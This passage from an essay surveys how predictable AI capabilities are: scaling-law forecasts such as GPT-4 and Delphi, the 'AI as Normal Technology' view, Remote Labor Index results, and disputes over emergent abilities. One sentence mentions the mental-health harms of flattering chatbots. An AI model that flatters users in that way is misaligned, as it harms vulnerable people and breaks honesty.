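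This is better evidence than a curve drawn through past results, because OpenAI's prediction could have turned out wrong. But the method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. That excludes skills the small models lack entirely, which are the ones that cause surprise. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, its training compute and the fitted constants, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation behind the published graph.

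The report also describes a task on which extrapolation failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must say whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet was still a bad one, but the larger of the earlier models were more likely to judge it by the outcome, so accuracy fell as models grew. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better. Alongside its successful forecasts, OpenAI presented this as an example of a capability that "remain[s] hard to predict".

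### The Delphi forecasts

In 2026 Will Held of Open Athena and the Marin community, which develops language models in public, repeated the exercise with everything open to inspection. They trained the Delphi models, a series that uses one recipe at increasing scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve sizes from this series, from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Every size except the largest has three models trained from different random seeds, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

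Marin's *About Delphi* gives the main result. Held and his collaborators fitted a scaling law to the small models and registered a forecast of the largest model's loss. That model used 10²³ FLOPs and 628 billion tokens. The forecast was a 300-fold extrapolation in compute, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it.

An error of 0.2% is a real success, because loss changes substantially over that range. On DeepMind's published constants, a 300-fold increase in compute that ended at Chinchilla's size would lower the loss from about 2.27 to 1.94, so a forecast of no improvement would be about 17% out. Delphi is a careful public check of the method, but at a scale well below that of the leading companies' models. Its largest run used only about a sixth of the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022.

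The same group has since registered another forecast, for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 and that the finished model achieved a lower one. Forecasters should count the difference as an error, even though a lower loss is good for the developer. The error can be identified because the team registered its prediction beforehand.

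### What has to stay the same

All these forecasts hold the training recipe, the data and the test text fixed. The predictability is partly natural and partly the result of careful engineering.

The recipe covers the design of the network and choices such as the learning rate. OpenAI says that a large focus of the GPT-4 project was building training methods that behave predictably across scales, because adjusting settings by trial and error is impractical on a run that large. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) shows that the loss curves of large and small models fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, but only when developers change the settings with model size according to a particular rule. Delphi's recipe likewise includes a rule for lowering the learning rate as training runs get longer.

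The constants are specific to the mixture of text they were fitted on. Hoffmann and colleagues checked two other collections, one of web text and one of computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. But they never trained a model on the same text twice. D in their formula counts fresh tokens, so the fit doesn't cover what happens when a company runs short of new text and starts repeating old text.

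The test text and its division into tokens must also stay the same, because both affect the loss. Even then, a smooth trend in the average loss can hide differences between kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) used 255 models to measure separately the initial performance gap between two kinds of text and how fast performance on each improves. Regional varieties of English were one of its test cases. A developer could forecast the average correctly and still be wrong about whether the model's performance on one country's English was catching up with its performance on others.

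Companies often change their recipes and data, usually because they have found something better. A scaling law can predict how the current recipe will perform with more compute, but not when someone will invent the next one. A law fitted to one recipe could have predicted the 2026 acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's losses only if larger scale were the sole cause. Earlier, Hoffmann's correction lowered the loss that developers could expect from a given compute budget, an improvement that nobody could have predicted from the 2020 formula.

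### From better prediction to greater ability

Proponents think loss must measure more than how well a program guesses words. If it didn't, scaling laws would interest few people outside the field.

To produce text, people add up figures, follow a proof, remember what a colleague said or describe what a machine did when they switched it on. A model can predict much of the result from shallow patterns such as spelling, grammar and common phrases, which are the easiest to learn. Once it has learned them, the remaining avoidable errors fall on harder tokens, such as the number after an equals sign or the printed output of a computer program. To predict such tokens reliably in new cases, a model needs some way to work out the sum or what the program will print. If the loss keeps falling towards its floor, the model must be learning more and more of the processes that produced the text.

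This view draws on an observation by Kaplan and colleagues that people can express and test the vast majority of reasoning tasks in language. They also suggested that a small fall in loss near its floor might bring a large improvement in quality. In the worked example, the irreducible loss E makes up 87% of Chinchilla's loss, so a drop from 1.94 to 1.86 is about 4% of the total but nearly 30% of the reducible part.

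Pachocki relies on the same link between prediction and intelligence when he urges developers to compare models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors see where the company stands.

The argument is persuasive about the general direction but weaker about any particular skill, because a model can lower its loss in many ways. If it memorises more names and dates, or better imitates the habits of a certain newspaper, its loss will fall without any gain in reasoning. Van Adrichem and colleagues warn that lower loss does not reliably mean better performance on tasks, and OpenAI found that results on a single programming problem can get worse with scale. Conversely, later training adds ability without lowering the base model's loss.

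The argument doesn't provide dates either. A forecaster would need to know what loss brings a given ability and when somebody will train a model that reaches that loss, and the formula contains neither. In the hypothetical addition problems, mastering one token in 100,000 lowered the average loss by 0.00005. The fall from 1.94 to 1.86 could include more than 1,400 improvements of that size. We can calculate the total fall in advance without knowing which skills will produce it.

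Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss may hide changes in particular abilities, just as the inventions behind economic growth can't be identified from its smooth aggregate trend. The loss of the largest Delphi model was predicted closely, but when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard scaling law to the small models' scores on grade-school mathematics problems, the prediction for the largest model was 13 percentage points below its actual score of only 25.9%.

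## The view that AI is a normal general-purpose technology

The two views described so far are about what models can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus more on how those abilities change the economy and people's lives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the largest changes take decades. If so, a sudden gain in ability need not cause a sudden change in society.

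"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper argues against viewing AI as something like a separate species, which acts on its own and may become far more intelligent than people.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is normal technology has three parts. They describe today's AI as a tool that people control. They predict that people will stay in control for the foreseeable future, even of much more advanced systems, and that the effects on society will arrive slowly. They also recommend that governments gather better evidence and make society more resilient, so that it can cope with unforeseen harms. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

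In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. Only the economic argument bears on whether AI can surprise its creators.

The essay presents a worldview rather than a single proposition. It calls the future it describes a median outcome, attaches no probabilities to it, and declines to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045. So nobody can check it the way OpenAI could check its forecast of GPT-4's loss. But critics can examine its central causal claim, about the steps between a new method and its effects.

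### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through the economy). They split diffusion into early adoption and the deeper adaptation of organizations and laws. The examples below come from slides Narayanan made to present the essay.

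| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Turning a capable model into a dependable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People have to learn new ways of working |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization of software | Organizations, rules and laws have to change |

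They expect the later stages to determine the overall pace because those stages depend on people and institutions. Users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform is much less certain because it often needs many parties to agree. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

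AI also tends to speed up steps that weren't holding anything back. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes four years to discover a drug and eight years to test it and get it approved. If AI makes discovery s times faster, the total time in years is

T = 4/s + 8

If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. Even instant discovery would leave eight years of trials. A better model can shorten only the discovery stage, unless it also changes how regulators and hospitals run trials.

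The guide's evidence for slow diffusion is weaker than its argument. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors said they asked chatbots for second opinions on diagnoses, up from 11% the year before. These figures show that people don't necessarily use the tools they have access to. But the guide also reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so at least some of what looks like slow human learning is poor product design, which a company can fix quickly. Neither figure covers how firms use models inside their own software.

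### What follows for surprise

On this view, a developer can be badly wrong about what its next model will do without leaving society equally unprepared. Benefits and harms come when people deploy and use a system, and each earlier stage gives companies, regulators and customers a chance to respond. Forecasts of capability therefore matter less than on the other two views.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's social consequences are harder to forecast than its technical progress, because they come from complicated interactions between people and the technology. They cite a forecast of the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2021. They found its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its social ones mostly wrong even in direction. AI companions and the mental-health harms of flattering chatbots took most observers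 by surprise, while the election manipulation that many had expected soon had not happened by September 2025.

Ganguli and colleagues expect surprises in a model's abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them mainly in society. Both can be right, because an unforeseen ability lets people do new things, and nobody can predict what those will be.

The claim that society has time to respond is stronger for effects that need many organizations to change, such as a rise in national productivity, than for harms that need only one user. The guide acknowledges that a company can now deliver a new ability to hundreds of millions of people immediately, whereas early internet users had years to get used to the internet as prices fell. Chatbot companions spread without any firm redesigning its workflow, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy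 to adopt AI. For these cases Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which helps only if it has been built beforehand.

### Doubts about benchmarks

*AI as Normal Technology* warns against reading the benchmark scores that capability charts usually show as measures of useful work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers. But the exam emphasizes knowledge of the law over a lawyer's practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard format on a computer. Language models are good at recalling and applying what they have memorized, so the exam overstates their readiness for legal practice. Narayanan and Kapoor see a general pattern in which the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be least like professional work.

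Reliability is a separate problem from accuracy. Two agents might each get 80% of tasks right, but one always fails on the same kind of task while the other fails unpredictably. Users of the first learn to do that kind of task themselves, but users of the second have to check everything. An accuracy score doesn't capture this difference. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

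These are good reasons not to infer economic effects from an exam score. But finding out how large the gap between tests and work is, and whether it is closing, requires testing AI on real jobs.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from professionals on Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

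An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI's version is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The team keeps 230 projects private so that developers can't train on them.

In October 2025 Manus, the best of six agents, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or about 1.2% of the value, so the agent succeeded mostly on the cheaper jobs. Evaluators judged nearly half of all the AI submissions to be of poor quality and over a third to be incomplete. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data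 visualizations.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

This very large change counts against reading the 2025 result as a sign that AI does well only on exams. Mazeika and colleagues built the index to be close to paid work, and no program can mark the answers. In this case the gap between tests and work narrowed quickly.

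The score shows that an agent could have delivered acceptable work after somebody had written a complete brief and collected the files. It still doesn't measure adoption or its effects, such as how many clients hired agents or how many freelancers lost contracts. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams, such as project management. They also left out physical work and jobs whose results take time to appear.

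A client who uses an agent that succeeds 41% of the time must also work out which projects succeeded. The evaluators needed about 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a client would not have. On a $200 job, checking the work and redoing the failures could use up much of the saving. The original evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when almost every submission fails. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI work became more complex.

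The index also gives some support to the distinction between models and products. In 2025, GPT-5 passed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a graphical interface. Both rates are very low, but the same model did about twice as well with different software around it.

Mazeika and colleagues themselves reject the idea that AI is like earlier automation. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but they couldn't do the other jobs those people retrained for. An AI with general cognitive skills might be able to. If they are right, AI could affect work differently from earlier general-purpose technologies even if it spreads just as slowly.

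### The authors' position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor had answered the general form of this challenge before the new score came out. The guide explains that they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt them, just as the disappointment over GPT-5 shouldn't have persuaded anyone that they were right. On 10 November, the day after Anthropic published its result, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and human and organizational change to limit the pace of transformation.

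They also criticize people who point to a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. If clinical trials delay new medicines, the next question is how to make trials faster. The eight years of testing in the drug example are partly a matter of policy, so society can choose to speed up diffusion.

A score of 41.3% is consistent with all this, but a score of 5% would have been too, so the index is weak evidence for or against their main claim. Testing that claim requires data on adoption and its effects.

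In their 2026 work, Kapoor and colleagues make a claim about capabilities that is easier to refute. They see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, describes how Kapoor's team tested this. They took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. The agent had to design its own project and write a paper, which the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded.

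They gave it 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Two projects are a very small sample, the model is older than the ones that scored 21% and 41% on freelance work, and some outside experts blamed the software around the model.

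Other groups have found similar limits. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall adds that a research task that seemed impressive when an AI did it in January felt almost trivial by November.

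The boundary is therefore moving, and it may not lie quite where Kapoor and colleagues put it. AI has improved at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though people rather than programs judge them. Those projects do, however, come with a clear brief. AI's remaining weakness may have more to do with choosing a goal, and noticing that it was a bad one, than with work that is hard to mark.

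Narayanan has become more guarded about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In a 2025 conversation with O'Reilly, he said that it would follow the same patterns as other advances. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the qualification matters, because a company that automates its own research does not have to wait for others to adopt the technology.

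### Where the three views make different predictions

All three views are compatible with a smooth loss curve and some jumps in ability, but they differ over what happens next. Someone who follows Ganguli and colleagues would expect trouble soon after a release, as users discover abilities the developer didn't know about. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to lag by years or decades. Freelance work is a good test of their view. If demand for human freelancers in the tested categories collapsed by 2028, that would count against it. Strong evidence for it would be if agents could pass nearly every project by then and clients still hired people for most of them.

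Researchers also disagree about how useful capability forecasts are. Those who trust scaling laws think an accurate forecast of loss gives planners most of what they need, and that the remaining task is to connect loss to abilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government that knew exactly what AI would be able to do next year would still know little about how those abilities would affect society.

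Critics such as theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, think the disagreement is entirely about whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. That is too simple, because some delays involve waiting rather than work. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however capable the person or AI running it. But many barriers are tasks such as retraining staff or rewriting procedures, and an AI that could do them would help remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

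The two camps also disagree about how far AI can exceed people. Scaling laws don't imply that progress will stop at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They suspect that good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error that would remain even with the best use of the available information. The constant E in the loss formula is a similar floor, so the disagreement is over how close human forecasters already are to the floor for their task. Their prediction about forecasting would survive a tie between AI and teams of expert forecasters, but a clear and lasting lead for AI would refute it.

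## Whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from how ability is scored

All three views allow for sudden jumps in ability. In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the published jumps come from the scoring method. If most of them do, the claim that AI is unusually surprising loses much of its best-known evidence.

### The cases collected in 2022

A few months after Ganguli and colleagues called for a systematic study of how common jumps are, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) began one in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and infer from this that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of test score against training compute, the score for such an ability stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises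 well above it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted published results for five families of models and trained no new ones. Two of the researchers also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by how scores changed with model size. They classed 67 tasks, nearly a third, as emergent, meaning that scores jumped, and 58 as smooth. On another 45 no model beat guessing, and the remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted no group. But 42 of the 67 emergent tasks showed a jump only with Google's PaLM, which came in just three sizes, each about eight times larger than the last. Almost any improvement looks abrupt with so few points.

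"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a graph of scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion (10²³ FLOPs). Another graph covers Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. OpenAI had suggested that GPT-3's basic design might be the reason, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, which showed that OpenAI had drawn the wrong conclusion from the flat scores.

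The model sizes in these graphs have not proved to be fixed thresholds. Wei and colleagues warned that they might not be, since a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had scored near chance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA family can outscore the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam, because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text.

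### How steady progress can look like a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the smooth fall in loss. Suppose that as models grow, their loss on each token of an answer falls steadily. The probability p of getting a token right then rises steadily too, because

p = e^(−loss on that token)

Now suppose that an answer has K tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent,

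chance of a wholly correct answer ≈ p^K

average number of wrong tokens ≈ K × (1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to three models.

| Chance of getting each token right | Ten-token answer wholly right | Fifty-token answer wholly right | Average wrong tokens out of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, which is only nine percentage points more accurate on each token. But on the fifty-token task, the weakest model seems to lack the ability and the strongest seems to have acquired it.

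A short test makes a jump in ability look more sudden. A model with a 0.5% chance of answering each question correctly would get nothing right in about 60% of 100-question tests, so a graph would often show its ability as zero. Researchers also tend to have few large models to test, so the steep part of the curve has few points.

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula treats errors as independent, though they acknowledge that this is not quite true. A model that misreads a sum will probably get several digits wrong together. But the formula fits a detail in the 2022 survey, where GPT-3 models began to manage three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion. If accuracy on each digit improves steadily with model size, models should need to be larger to get longer answers right.

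### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

The researchers first tested the idea on arithmetic, giving two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. When they gave credit only for entirely correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions, and found that every model then scored above chance even when only entirely correct answers counted.

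This is good evidence that the small models had some skill at arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, with none in between.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" checked which scores the jumps in the BIG-Bench results appeared under, because most of the models were not available to run. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores showed any possible jump. Of the jumps labelled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 survey, over 92% appeared under just two scores. One gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and the other only if the output matches the expected answer exactly, so neither gives any credit for a near miss.

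The 92% would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two scoring methods, since the most common methods would produce the most jumps anyway. Some jumps may also be due to chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear.

LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice score, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

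Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Networks that compress and rebuild small photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Other networks improved smoothly at classifying single handwritten characters, but appeared to jump when they had to classify three correctly to earn a point.

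The image experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but they don't show how many published jumps arose that way. The published version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with HAI, Stanford's AI institute, and said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

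### The score that people care about

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often want an exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and not very useful. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic, because if the right answer is 9,310, an answer of 5,310 has only one wrong digit but is 4,000 too low.

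Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many jumps in ability disappear when ability is scored differently. But reasoning often takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result, so the sharp rise in success matters to anyone who relies on the answer.

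Schaeffer and colleagues focus on how the model changes, while Wei and Barak focus on what a user can do with it, so both can be right. In the fifty-token example, the model improves gradually, but a user goes from almost never getting a correct answer to getting one more than half the time.

Wei also argued that some jumps survive partial credit. In the 2022 survey, three BIG-Bench tasks still showed jumps under every score the benchmark provided, including some that give credit for partly correct text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two common scores of this kind, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. Wei's other example, a task that involves converting text from the phonetic alphabet, is harder to dismiss because even the loss has a large kink.

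Wei thought a smooth score would matter a great deal if it could predict the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from unscrambling words that supports his doubt. Token edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and it was not closely correlated with the share of words that models got exactly right. It also did not reliably separate hard questions from easy ones.

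### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, plotted ability against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with the same design on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave the copies 12 tests.

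On eight tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and sets of grade-school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

The team then re-marked the two exams with continuous scores (the probability a model gave to the right option, and the Brier score), and the turning point remained.

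This seems to contradict the LaMDA result, partly because the two disagree about what counts as improvement. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. If the right answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

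Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They argue that only the largest model beat chance on the four rescored LaMDA tasks, so the smooth curves still hide a jump. Their argument depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

The 2022 survey contains similar evidence from three multiple-choice tasks. Among the smaller models, loss on both right and wrong answers fell with size, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose. Loss can therefore fall smoothly because a model's probabilities better reflect its uncertainty, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

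Scores climb gradually after the threshold that Du and colleagues found, so it is a bend in the curve. They did not rescore the mathematics problems on a continuous scale. The threshold value of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokenizer.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model also passed the threshold, and its entire training run used about one-eighteenth as much compute as the largest model's. A developer could therefore locate the bend by training a small model for a long time, then estimate when a larger one would reach it. But the team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four tests. Those results alone would have given a forecaster no sign of where the bend was.

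### Chance differences between training runs

Most scaling graphs show one model at each size. A second model trained the same way but with a different random seed would differ slightly, because the seed, a number chosen at the start, determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to investigate how much this matters.

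In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, repeating the training with 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, depending on whether the networks had learned a method that worked on longer sums. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The number of layers did have an abrupt effect. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded, but some with three did, although most still failed.

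Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. A company that trains one model at each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and report a threshold at the third size. A competitor using the same methods might find it at the second or fourth. In each case the difference between the failed model and the successful one is real, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

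Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing marking had created the two clusters. They scored each answer on a continuous measure, the loss on its worst token, and still found both clusters.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so they approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced part of the final layers with random values and trained the model further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. The results for the version with 500 million parameters depended on the share of exam questions:

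- At 5%, most of the 80 models scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format.
- At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above.
- Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher.

When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, all 80 copies of a model three times as large scored about 25% or more. Much of the jump therefore came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, a much narrower skill than knowing law or chemistry. The clusters also appeared in the loss on exam answers, but the models' ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. A developer could predict training loss accurately and still not know which cluster the next model would fall into.

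A company that trains its largest model only once can't tell from that run whether training another model the same way would produce the ability again. A forecast based on one model at each smaller size may also rest on a few lucky or unlucky runs. A better forecast would give both the probability that a model learns the ability and how well it will perform if it does.

Chance probably matters most near the threshold, since successful runs came to outnumber failed ones as models grew. It is uncertain how far this applies to leading models. The language models in the Qwen experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and all 80 copies started from the same trained network, so the runs were not fully independent.

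### Which jumps remain

GPT-3's arithmetic is the clearest case of a jump that disappears under a better scoring method. LaMDA's multiple-choice results are disputed, because whether they show a jump depends on what level of accuracy is treated as guessing. The bends found by Du and colleagues and the clusters found by Zhao and colleagues persist under continuous scores. Wei thinks the same would be true of cases like Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which accuracy fell as models grew until GPT-4 did much better.

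*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Part of its evidence comes from changes within a single training run. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces, change abruptly at the same moment. Such changes suggest that a network can reorganise quickly during training, but they don't show that a larger model will have an ability that smaller ones lack.

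Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), instead attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This explanation could make an ability less mysterious, but forecasters would still need to know at what scale the combination starts to work.

### Smooth curves and forecasts

Schaeffer and colleagues chose their scoring methods in 2023, when the results of the largest GPT-3 model were already known, so their smooth curves were not forecasts. To predict that model's performance on arithmetic, someone would have had to choose a suitable scoring method beforehand, extend the trend in smaller models' scores to the largest one, and convert the result into a rate of correct answers.

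Converting per-token accuracy into accuracy on whole answers magnifies small errors. If a forecaster expects a model to get 98% of tokens right and it gets 99%, the forecast chance of getting a fifty-token answer entirely right is 36%, while the true figure is 60%. The usual scaling laws also predict the average loss over a large body of text, not the loss on those fifty tokens. Barak notes that we may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it.

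A real jump, however, can be predictable. The jumps on Michaud and colleagues' artificial puzzles were predictable, and so is the bend at a loss of 2.2 once a developer has found it in a small model.

The test is therefore whether someone recorded an accurate prediction before seeing the result, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for most of the HumanEval programming problems.

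## Whether results on a task can be predicted from smaller models

OpenAI forecast most of GPT-4's coding results accurately, but only on problems that its small models sometimes solved. Researchers have since asked how often such forecasts work, and whether they are possible for tasks on which small models fail completely. The answers vary a good deal with the task and with details of method that might seem unimportant.

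### From compute to loss to a score

Many forecasters first fit a scaling law to a set of small models and use it to estimate a large model's loss. They then fit a curve relating the small models' scores to their losses, and use it to predict the large model's score from its estimated loss. The second step is reasonable because, as Du and colleagues found, models with equal loss tend to get similar scores.

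Each step adds error, and the second can magnify the error from the first. The curve from loss to score is often S-shaped: flat while models fail, steep as they improve, and flat again near a perfect score. Take an invented task on which

score = 1 / (1 + e^(20 × (loss − 0.6)))

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the loss is 0.03 too high. If the true loss is 0.9, the forecast score is 0.1% and the true score is 0.2%, so the error hardly matters. If the true loss is 0.6, the forecast score is 35% and the true score is 50%.

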